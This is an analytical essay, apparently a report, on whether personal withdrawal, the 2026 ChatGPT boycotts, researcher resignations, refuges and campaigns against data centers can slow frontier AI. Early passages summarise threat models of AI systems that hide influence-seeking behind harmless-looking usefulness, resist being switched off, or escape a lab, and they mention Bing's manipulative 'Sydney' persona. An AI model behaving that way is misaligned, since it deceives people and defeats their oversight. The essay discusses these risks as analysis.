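Dependence on an obedient AI system would give power to the company that runs it, not to the machines. Electricity is a similar case. Rich countries couldn't give it up without many deaths, but electricity has no aims that it could use their dependence to pursue. The dependence instead gives power over them to whoever can cut off the supply or set its price, which is one reason governments regulate utilities. Other people might still suffer from a company's control of AI, as they do in Kaczynski's scenario of rule by an elite.

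People already depend on agents, though AI's ability to be one, to choose its own steps toward a goal, may set it apart from electricity. Patients rely on surgeons whose decisions they can't judge, but surgeons don't rule them, because other surgeons and the courts can judge those decisions and act against bad ones. Machines would be in effective control only if nobody could both recognize a bad decision and overturn it.

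In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers and said they couldn't go back, both because they would have no alternative and because the AI workers could stop them. The first reason is dependence, but the second is control, which requires machines that would resist people. The largest gap in Kaczynski's argument is that dependence doesn't by itself produce such machines.

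*What failure looks like* describes two ways that dependence could put machines in control. In one, the machines never resist human control. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, so a police force that uses it to reduce complaints may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Officials could still overrule the system, but they would see no reason to in the figures. As society grew more complicated, people would need AI to work out what was wrong with the figures, and that AI would also be pursuing a measurable goal.

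The other way does involve resistance. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would have good reason to be useful and look harmless until people depended on them too much to recover from their misbehavior. Christiano thought it very plausible that such systems would arise by default, but said he didn't know how often. If they are rare or easy to detect, a society could depend heavily on AI without losing control in this way.

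People could suddenly lose control of AI without depending on it. A sufficiently capable system could escape from a laboratory before any hospital or bank relied on it. Manual fallbacks elsewhere wouldn't prevent that, though they could affect what happened next. Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one automated system after another might fail and people could no longer do the work themselves. Reducing dependence would help people survive such a failure, even if it did little to prevent one.

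### When institutions stop needing people

Kaczynski worries that people will come to depend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that once institutions no longer need people, a government might still be able to switch off its AI systems but have little reason to do so for its citizens' sake.

Some argue that a state pays for schools when it needs educated workers, and has a reason to extend political rights when it needs willing soldiers. Even a dictatorship relies on police and troops, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work and automated forces kept order, people would lose some of this influence over the state even if elections continued.

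The remedies could make matters worse. If AI took most people's jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they needed, but they would rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

The main evidence for this mechanism is an analogy with oil. Governments funded by oil have less need to tax their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less responsive to those citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can evidently survive a windfall. Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, though, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

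*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the gradual disempowerment argument includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or their say in public life may organize against AI, and countries with different laws and welfare systems will adopt it at different speeds. That makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely, but the resistance might not succeed. The paper concedes that the direct impact of past machine-breaking was often short-lived, and suggests that workers and firms whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. Such a bloc could make it politically impossible to switch AI off long before people lost the technical ability to do so.

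Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but reply that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it. That assumes the state has already automated much of its surveillance and policing. Until then, it needs people to carry out its orders, so resistance has a better chance of succeeding.

### Remedies that keep the technology

If the danger is becoming unable to do without AI, people can try to preserve their ability to work without it while still using it. There are four main ways to do this, and each takes resources that a competitor could save by not doing it.

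**Staffed fallbacks.** An organization can keep enough trained people to do the essential work by hand, but it has to pay them and give them enough real work to stay in practice. In medicine, that practice can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If that benefit is real, a clinic that turns its software off on some days to keep its doctors in practice will miss some growths that it would have found with the software. Competition also discourages fallbacks, because they look like waste in every year that nothing goes wrong. A hospital or shipping company that cuts them can charge less, and its customers won't notice the difference until the system fails.

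Operators can run shutdown drills, switching a system off for a few hours to see what stops working. A drill measures disruption that operators would otherwise have to guess at, and repeated drills show whether it is growing. Kulveit and colleagues propose related metrics for whole economies, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But a drill interrupts service and can cause the accident it is meant to prepare for. Managers under pressure will schedule it for a quiet night and exempt the most important systems, which most need testing.

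**Limits on delegation.** A law can reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to fire a weapon or cut power to a city. This slows decisions and rules out good ones that nobody understands well enough to approve. Such a law can also remain in force after it has stopped working. An official who approves 500 machine recommendations a day complies with it without deciding anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Armies have a particular reason to get around such restrictions, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

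A bank that can switch between AI systems from several suppliers is less exposed to one company's failures or demands. But it has to pay for duplicate engineering and loses some of the convenience of a single system. Buyers also tend to pick the best or cheapest product, which can leave the others too weak to replace it.

Different suppliers' systems can also share faults. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile and manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Accounts of it spread online and entered the training data of later models, and Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. The harm was small, but because faults can spread this way, three suppliers may not provide three independent safeguards. A bank that can switch among them also still needs AI.

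A government can reduce the competitive penalty by imposing the same duty on everyone. Regulators already require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money. This usually costs more than borrowing, but a bank can bear the cost more easily because its rivals face it too. Regulators could similarly require every hospital or grid operator to maintain fallbacks and run drills. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors, which would spread the cost beyond the firms that keep people on.

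National rules don't bind other countries. Christiano expected that states that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

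How fast a country would fall behind its rivals depends on how much its precautions cost. A country that kept people doing work that AI did far better could lose ground quickly. Spending half a percent of output on trained staff and regular drills would give rivals only a small advantage, and the country would be better off than them if the AI systems failed. Competing countries are therefore most likely to keep cheap precautions, and precautions cost least while the old staff and equipment are still in place.

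## Does personal or communal withdrawal slow AI?

A person who distrusts AI can stop using it without waiting for a government or an employer to act. A group of families can go further by buying land and living there with few modern machines. Neither choice forces anyone else to give anything up, so withdrawal is the least objectionable form of refusal. But it does very little to slow AI unless the people who withdraw are hard to replace or lead many others to act.

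Abstention is also rarely complete. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), a syndicated article, points out that people can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps but can't avoid the AI built into search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Someone who gives up chatbots still helps pay for AI through their bank.

### If 1 percent of users left

On October 6, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, a figure that Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted down from the audience. At the next year's conference, on September 29, 2026, Altman put the number at 1.2 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Suppose that 1 percent of those users, or 12 million people, then left for good:

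- growth: 400 million users ÷ 358 days ≈ 1.12 million a day
- time to make up the loss: 12 million ÷ 1.12 million a day ≈ 11 days

The calculation assumes steady growth, which ChatGPT didn't have. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News. Making up the loss would take about 17 days at the pace before that date and about 9 days at the pace after it. In December, OpenAI was still saying "over 1.2 billion", according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Growth may or may not have slowed by then, since the total at the old pace would have been about 1.27 billion, which also fits that description. If growth stops, new users will no longer make up for the people who leave.

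OpenAI may also have changed what it counts. The billion active users it announced in the summer of 2026 were counted across all its platforms, including the programming tool Codex, according to businessnovinite.bg's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*. If the 1.2 billion figure also covers all platforms, part of the apparent growth comes from adding products together, and ChatGPT alone would need longer than eleven days to recover.

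Most of the newcomers would have joined anyway, so they don't cancel the effect of the departures. ChatGPT would still have 12 million fewer users than it otherwise would, and it would reach each later total roughly eleven days late. The delay to more capable AI would probably be much shorter, because developers need users mainly for revenue.

Most ChatGPT users bring OpenAI very little revenue. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) considers a case in which 10 million people leave, one in 20 of them a paying subscriber. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. OpenAI says business customers supplied more than 40 percent of its revenue that year, and a person who quits at home doesn't cancel their employer's contract. A free user who leaves may even save the company money,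 since answering their questions takes computing power that OpenAI could use for something else.

### Why small refusals get lost

Even if everyone would be safer without frontier AI, each user has little reason to quit alone. Someone who cancels loses the chatbot's help, while any reduction in risk is tiny and spread over eight billion people. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if everyone made a sacrifice, but each member does better by leaving it to the others.

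Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, used a shared pasture to illustrate the problem. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Garrett Hardin, an ecologist, was writing about population growth, and he wanted to limit people's freedom to have children. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who listened would have fewer descendants than those who didn't. Children tend to take after their parents, through genes or upbringing, so each generation would contain fewer people who listen.

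Hardin's argument has predicted birth rates poorly. Families in most countries have far fewer children than in 1968, usually without coercion, partly because people pick up attitudes from many others besides their parents. Similarly, people who abstain from AI don't die out, and they can persuade their friends to abstain. The argument applies better to companies, since competition penalizes those that hold back, as in Kaczynski's theory of self-propagating systems.

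In a later version of the argument, written for Econlib, Hardin said that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all". The nonangel gains an advantage, and some of the angels see themselves losing out and give up their restraint. Something like this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks of its models. It argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

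Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that a majority accepts and that bind everyone. His argument is a reason to doubt that volunteers can restrain an industry, but it doesn't excuse a company that joins the AI race. A company that sees the danger can stay out and campaign for binding limits at the same time.

Consumer pressure is weaker still because investors pay for revenue they expect years from now. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reports that OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That valuation is 250 times what OpenAI would lose in a year if Alberto's 10 million people left. Refusal could still matter if it changed what investors expect. Marketing professor Scott Galloway, whose video inspired one of the 2026 boycotts, argued that the effects of a drop in OpenAI's subscriber numbers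 could spread through the stock market. But OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It still expected investors to value it at $1.4 trillion, so a delay of eleven days would be unlikely to alarm them.

Kaczynski lived off the grid, but he didn't expect to change society by setting an example. In paragraph 190 of his manifesto, he advised revolutionaries to present ordinary Americans as victims of advertising and direct their hostility at the elite, rather than condemn the public for what it buys. His reasons were tactical, and he said that blaming the public would be equally consistent with the facts. Blaming the public would hurt a peaceful campaign too, since people rarely join a movement that begins by accusing them.

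### Reasons to withdraw anyway

People can have reasons to stop using AI besides the small effect that stopping has on it. Many people won't buy stolen goods even when the thief could easily sell them to someone else, because they don't want to take part in the theft. A person who believes that a company is endangering everyone can refuse its products for the same reason. This is a good reason to abstain, although it doesn't reduce the danger.

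Visible refusal can also influence people who haven't made up their minds. The AI Resist List treats refusing as one of four overlapping modes of resistance, alongside resisting, reclaiming and reimagining. Molnar explains that its compilers want to challenge the claim that AI's growth is inevitable. A successful architect who works without AI is evidence that architects don't need it. Refusal is a stronger signal when it requires a sacrifice, because onlookers can then rule out indifference. An architect who loses commissions over it must be sincere, but could still be wrong about the danger.

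Abstainers may also preserve skills that a society would need if it had to switch off its AI. A family that moves to a remote farm learns to grow food without machines, but the society would need people who can run a hospital, a payment system or a power grid without AI. Nurses and engineers who stay in their jobs and keep practicing without AI are more useful for that purpose than people who leave.

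### The Amish

The Amish are the best evidence that people can live differently, since they have refused popular technologies for more than a century while living among people who use them. A typical church district has a few dozen families and its own *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules on dress, conduct and machines. Members reaffirm it twice a year before communion, and the church can exclude a baptized member who keeps breaking it.

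Amish rules often distinguish between using a machine and owning it. Members of the large settlement in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, may ride in a neighbor's car but not buy one. They don't connect their homes to the public grid, but they use batteries, and many of their workshops run tools on compressed air. These distinctions usually have a purpose, even if they look inconsistent to outsiders. For example, a hired ride gets someone to a hospital without scattering families as car ownership would.

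A shared rule also solves the collective action problem inside the community. An American family that gives up its car on its own may no longer be able to reach work, shops or friends. An Amish family has neighbors, a church and a school within reach of a buggy because nobody nearby has a car either. The shared rule is Hardin's mutual coercion on a small scale, except that people join as adults and can leave the district, though those who leave may lose close contact with their relatives.

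The Amish also show that a group can refuse a technology without dwindling if it can raise its children to refuse it too. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated that the Amish population passed 400,000 in 2024, and it has been doubling about every 20 years. The Amish have large families, and most of their children choose baptism. Hardin's prediction that people who hold back will dwindle concerned people who limit their families, which the Amish don't do.

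The Amish have had little effect on technology outside their settlements. They make up about 0.1 percent of the American population, and carmakers never needed their business. They have won some concessions for themselves, such as the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade.

The success of the Amish also doesn't show that a whole country could live as they do. Amish families rely on outsiders for hospitals, hired drivers and many of their furniture customers. The United States also defends them, although they are pacifists. A country that withdrew from AI would have to provide all this itself or depend on countries that hadn't withdrawn.

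### The boycotts of 2026

Dozens of left-leaning young Americans launched a campaign called QuitGPT in late January 2026. They objected to OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration, including $25 million that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given to a political fund supporting Trump. About 17,000 people had signed up by mid-February, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

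The QuitGPT campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on a classified military network. Its rival Anthropic had refused to work with the Pentagon without guarantees against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 28, U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, and downloads fell 13 percent, according to Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). The campaign soon claimed 2.5 million participants, or about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's users. That total also includes people who had only pledged to quit or shared news of their boycott online, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

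Anthropic gained many of the customers that OpenAI lost. Downloads of Claude rose 51 percent on the day that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped, and Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) describes Claude passing ChatGPT in Apple's rankings. That was a success for people who objected to OpenAI's military contract, but for anyone who wants less frontier AI, it only moved customers from one frontier developer to another. Switching subscriptions would reduce the danger only if Anthropic were enough more careful than OpenAI to outweigh the extra research that the money funds.

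The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argued that boycotts such as the one against Bud Light in 2023 worked because they had a clear target and people had good alternatives. That makes sense for a campaign against one company, but a boycott is useless against the industry if people just switch to other companies' chatbots.

The boycott didn't stop OpenAI from growing. Its reported weekly users rose from 900 million to 1.2 billion over the next seven months. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported that QuitGPT was still urging people to delete the app in June. Growth might have been faster without the campaign, so the user totals don't rule out an effect. Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already dropped from 69 to 45 percent in the year before the boycott, as competitors improved, so OpenAI's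 falling market share can't establish that the boycott had an effect.

Alberto cites an experiment on whether a committed minority can change a group's behavior. The sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues let groups of 20 people settle on a convention, then had planted participants try to overturn it. The planted participants failed when they made up less than 25 percent of the group, but at 25 percent the whole group switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in early 2026 would have been 225 million people. The comparison with chatbot use is weak, as Alberto partly acknowledges, because participants earned money by matching one another, whereas a person can benefit from a chatbot whatever other people do. A tipping point is more plausible for manners, such as whether colleagues think less of someone who sends them a report written by AI.

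### Researchers who resign

A company takes longer to replace an experienced AI researcher than a subscriber. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, then left the industry that September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mrinank Sharma had quit Anthropic in February to write and study poetry, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026). Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind in June, according to NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026).

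There is no evidence that any of these departures slowed a company's training of new models, but Coxon's had a clearer effect on public discussion. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier resignations hadn't drawn such public support from important staff who remained. A volunteer with the campaign group Pause AI helped organize an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

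Within days, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution", and that month two members of Congress introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator existed. But pressure had been building before Coxon left. At the end of July, more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a coordinated slowdown, and in August OpenAI had halted training of its latest models for two weeks. Coxon's resignation probably added to the pressure, though nobody can say how much.

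Hardin's worry applies more strongly to resignations than to boycotts. If the most frightened researchers leave, the people still making decisions are, on average, less frightened. Coxon believed that many of his colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger and stayed because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. They could be right about their own influence, but the same reasoning would lead worried researchers at every competing company to stay.

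The effect of a resignation also depends on what the researcher was working on. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his departure took labor away from the work he considered dangerous. Turner had worked on keeping advanced systems aligned with human objectives. When such a researcher leaves, the company may build just as fast with less protection, unless the researcher's warnings do more good than their work did. Turner has continued his research independently, which reduces the loss. A coordinated walkout by many staff would be much harder for a company to absorb than a few separate exits.

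### Would living apart protect anyone?

Some people who withdraw want to survive a catastrophe rather than prevent it. Researchers have studied refuges for this purpose, mostly for disasters other than AI. In a 2015 paper in *Futures*, Nick Beckstead asked when a purpose-built refuge would determine whether civilization recovered. He found few such cases, because most disasters would either leave enough survivors elsewhere or be too severe for the refuge to survive either. Submarine crews, people in existing bunkers and remote peoples already provide some of the same insurance.

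Islands look more promising for certain disasters. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. They later identified islands that could feed their people through a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. In a 2019 survey, Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green argued that the number and variety of islands raises the odds that at least one would escape a given catastrophe. They also listed weaknesses, including tsunamis and diseases that birds carry.

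The best islands on these lists haven't given up technology. Australia and New Zealand rank well partly because they are rich, stable countries that produce more food than they eat. Their advantage is distance, which helps against a virus because people have to carry it there. Time helps too, since epidemics end and smoke eventually leaves the atmosphere.

Hiding somewhere remote or waiting would offer little protection from an AI system that had defeated the world's governments. The system could reach an island using ships, aircraft or whatever else those governments had left behind. It might treat the survivors as a threat, or seek their land and minerals. It might also still be operating ten years later, so people who had waited that long in a bunker could come out to the same danger.

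A refuge could help in a less complete disaster. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, an island that closed its border in time would be as safe as in any other pandemic. If automated payment and freight systems failed together, a village that grew its own food would cope better than a city. In both cases the refuge protects people from a familiar kind of disaster, even though AI caused it.

If AI caused a catastrophe gradually, a separate community would depend on the goodwill of the state around it. The Amish keep their schools because a court respected their religious freedom, and a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to respect that freedom. The Amish also need land, and rising prices in Lancaster County have already pushed many Amish men out of farming and into workshops. Some families have moved to cheaper states, but if companies run largely by AI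 wanted farmland for power stations and data centers, they could outbid the Amish there too.

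## Can campaigns against data centers slow AI?

Frontier AI needs data centers, buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. A developer can make up for lost subscribers in days, but it can't train a model without space for the chips and enough power to run them. Whatever their reasons, residents who persuade a county to turn down a data center are withholding something developers need. Most of their campaigns are lawful, and violence such as the Indianapolis shooting is rare. The campaigns have so far held up many projects, but only a small part of the capacity developers expect to open soon.

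### What opponents have stopped

Opponents blocked or delayed data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition across the United States (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects*, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* puts the total for the first three months of 2026 at about $130 billion, from at least 75 projects. Over the same months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 (Fortune, 2026). The value of blocked or delayed projects fell to $68 billion in the second quarter.

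These totals overstate what opponents have prevented, because a delayed project adds its full value, just as a blocked one does. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. The figures rest on public sources and estimates. The report also cautions that blaming delays on opposition alone is too simple, since projects also wait for power, permits and money.

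Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, and sells the detailed reports behind its headline figures. Because it sells research on political risk, it has some reason to make that risk look large. Its figures may still be accurate, but this is a reason to compare them with other counts. Relae, a climate company, counts only the projects that community opposition has stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

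Many of the projects that opponents fight would never have opened anyway. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, judged only about 35 percent of planned American projects credible. Developers announce more than they intend to build, partly because they don't know which sites will get power. Stopping a project that had no customer or financing doesn't reduce the supply of compute, even if its announced value was $5 billion.

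### Zoning, pauses and lawsuits

Local opponents rely mainly on zoning, the rules about what owners may build on their land. Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned four parcels for a $6 billion data center, but residents petitioned for a vote, and in November 2026 voters rejected all four changes. Developers sometimes withdraw before a vote. Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and the land will be used for housing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

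Local governments can also impose a moratorium, a temporary legal ban that usually stops officials from accepting new applications while they write rules. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Some acted before anyone had proposed a specific project, including Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. But local governments have only the powers their state gives them. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026).

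A state can block far more data center construction than a county. New York imposed a one-year ban on new data centers over 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature also passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, as MultiState notes.

National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses on data centers in Texas. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals to switch on those of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers. The regulator resumed issuing them on November 16, but by the end of that month there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

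Developers can challenge these campaigns in court. In Marana, Arizona, a developer and a residents' group each sued the town over petitions for a vote on a 600-acre campus, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. Many states also protect "vested rights", so a new rule can't cancel an approval a developer already holds.

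These protections help explain why local moratoria have had so little effect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, compared more than 300 moratoria with the records of thousands of projects. Data centers in the affected areas would use about 21 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's peak demand, but the moratoria were likely to delay only 2.3 gigawatts (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Developers expected to open 38 gigawatts of data centers nationwide in 2027.

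A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site and takes effect while the developer still needs approval. Michigan's 45 moratoria affected almost nothing. One Google campus there is on land that officials had already zoned for data processing. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted its pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special exception, and the pause pushed local approval into the next year. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project. The 2.3-gigawatt figure excludes Texas's pause on state permits, so the full effect of government restrictions was probably larger.

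### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the results. Some of the other measures required public votes on large projects, and a few had no legal force. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

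Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) reports that median support for limits was about 77 percent both in counties that voted for Donald Trump and in those that voted for Kamala Harris. In Piqua, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters backed a measure aimed at a 1.4-gigawatt Meta campus. Voters there also removed the mayor and two other commissioners.

The measures directly affect little computing. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* puts the affected capacity at 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts or more, counting only projects with a reported size. Cleanview, which tracks data centers and power plants, considers the elections for governor more important. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states have 41 percent of the country's planned data center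 capacity, including all of OpenAI's planned sites.

But much of that planned capacity is speculative, and the pledges mostly concern new construction. Rystad Energy estimates in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that only 16 percent of the planned capacity it expects developers to complete still needs approval. About half of the capacity developers plan for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. Rystad expects slow construction to delay far more capacity than the pauses will.

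Construction did slow before the election. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* used satellite images to find that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September, down 28 percent from the previous quarter. But that was still 55 percent more than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on record. Nobody has shown how much of the drop opposition caused.

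### How long a delay would last

A loss of compute can be converted into a delay. Suppose that developers' compute grows *g*-fold each year, and that opponents remove a fraction *f* of it without changing the growth rate. Developers then have 1 − *f* of what they would otherwise have had. After *d* more years of growth they have (1 − *f*) × *g*^*d*, and they have caught up when this equals 1. Solving for *d* gives:

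delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

If compute grows fivefold a year, losing 20 percent of it delays developers by 0.223 ÷ 1.609 years, or about 1.7 months. The delay is longer if compute only doubles each year:

| Compute lost | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year | Delay if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 12 months |

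Local moratoria and New York's ban have so far achieved close to what the top row shows, since 2.3 gigawatts is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to open in 2027. With fivefold growth, that is a delay of two weeks. This overstates the delay, because developers will also have the data centers they opened before 2027. Even losing half of all compute, far more than opponents have come close to achieving, would cause a delay of less than six months if growth then continued at the same pace.

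The formula understates the delay if opponents also slow growth. If new limits on grid connections cut growth from fivefold to threefold a year, developers would need 2.9 years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in two, a delay of 11 months. Growth that would have taken four years would take almost six, a delay of 22 months. A lasting cap on how much capacity companies can add each year would therefore slow AI much more than a single large cancellation.

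The length of the delay depends heavily on the growth rate. If the pauses last another year, Rystad expects the United States to have about 170 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a loss of 4 percent. At fivefold annual growth, developers would make that up in nine days. But Rystad expects them to add only about 49 gigawatts in 2029 and 2030 combined, and at that pace 7 gigawatts would take between three and four months to build. The delay in computing would be shorter, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

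The formula can also overstate the delay. If opponents block 20 percent of compute but developers replace four-fifths of the blocked compute at other sites, the net loss is 4 percent, and the delay falls from 1.7 months to nine days. Better software also shortens the delay. If it triples what developers can do with each chip every year, their effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and losing 20 percent delays them by one month. But software research needs compute too, so a serious shortage could slow those improvements.

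Developers can also choose which uses of their compute to cut. Data centers train new models, but they also run chatbots, video streaming and most other internet services. A company that loses a fifth of its capacity could make free users wait longer and keep all the compute planned for its next training run. It would lose some customers, but it might still release a more capable model on schedule.

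### Whether blocked projects move

Archie Hall of The Economist, after visiting Michigan and Ohio, guessed that moratoria affect where companies build more than whether they build. Nieboer, an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus, reports that American developers already hold land for an estimated 272 gigawatts, and expects them to line up more backup sites as approvals become less certain. Candidates who wanted moratoria lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, so developers might go there. They can also go abroad. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia the day after the American elections.

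Data center companies will build far from their old hubs when they have a reason to, and the industry's geography can change quickly. The Nordic countries' share of the European market rose from under 10 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share of the older hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) shrank to 23 percent, according to figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*. These figures don't show that local opposition drove companies north, since the Nordic countries' cool climate could also have attracted them.

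A new site is useful only if it has power, and power is scarce. In August, requests in ERCOT's queue totaled more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due to open in 2026 because of power limits, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. A developer who leaves a site with a grid connection may have to join the back of another queue.

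The shortage is smaller than the queues suggest, because developers often apply for connections they won't use. In September, ERCOT excluded projects totaling 302 gigawatts from its first group study of these requests and put only 66 gigawatts in the top tier. SemiAnalysis disputes claims that half of the data centers due in 2026 are late. It says its forecast for those that the largest technology companies build for themselves changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis and Sightline both sell research on the industry, so neither is disinterested. The satellite images support SemiAnalysis's view that the buildout is continuing, but they show when construction starts, not when a data center gets power.

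Developers can avoid the grid queue by building their own power plants. Texas has issued permits for 24 gigawatts of gas plants at data centers, including 2.9 gigawatts that it approved within days of lifting its pause on permits, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Only about 3 gigawatts of this capacity is running or under construction. Opponents can also target the air permits that gas plants need, which a new governor may be able to delay.

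Whether scarcity makes a blocked project harder to replace depends on what is scarce. If sites with power are scarcest, blocking one reduces total compute. If chips are scarcer, the chips meant for the blocked site go to another one, and the total stays the same. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy, an energy research firm, thought that if the new Texas governor paused only projects without permits, investors should worry more about the supply of chips.

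When one town refuses a data center, the project is likely to move elsewhere, because the next town may have land on the same power line. Less construction should move when several large states refuse together, since few other places could supply that much electricity quickly. Even then, projects that move abroad could leave people who fear AI worse off if the new host country supervises developers less closely.

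### What would satisfy the residents

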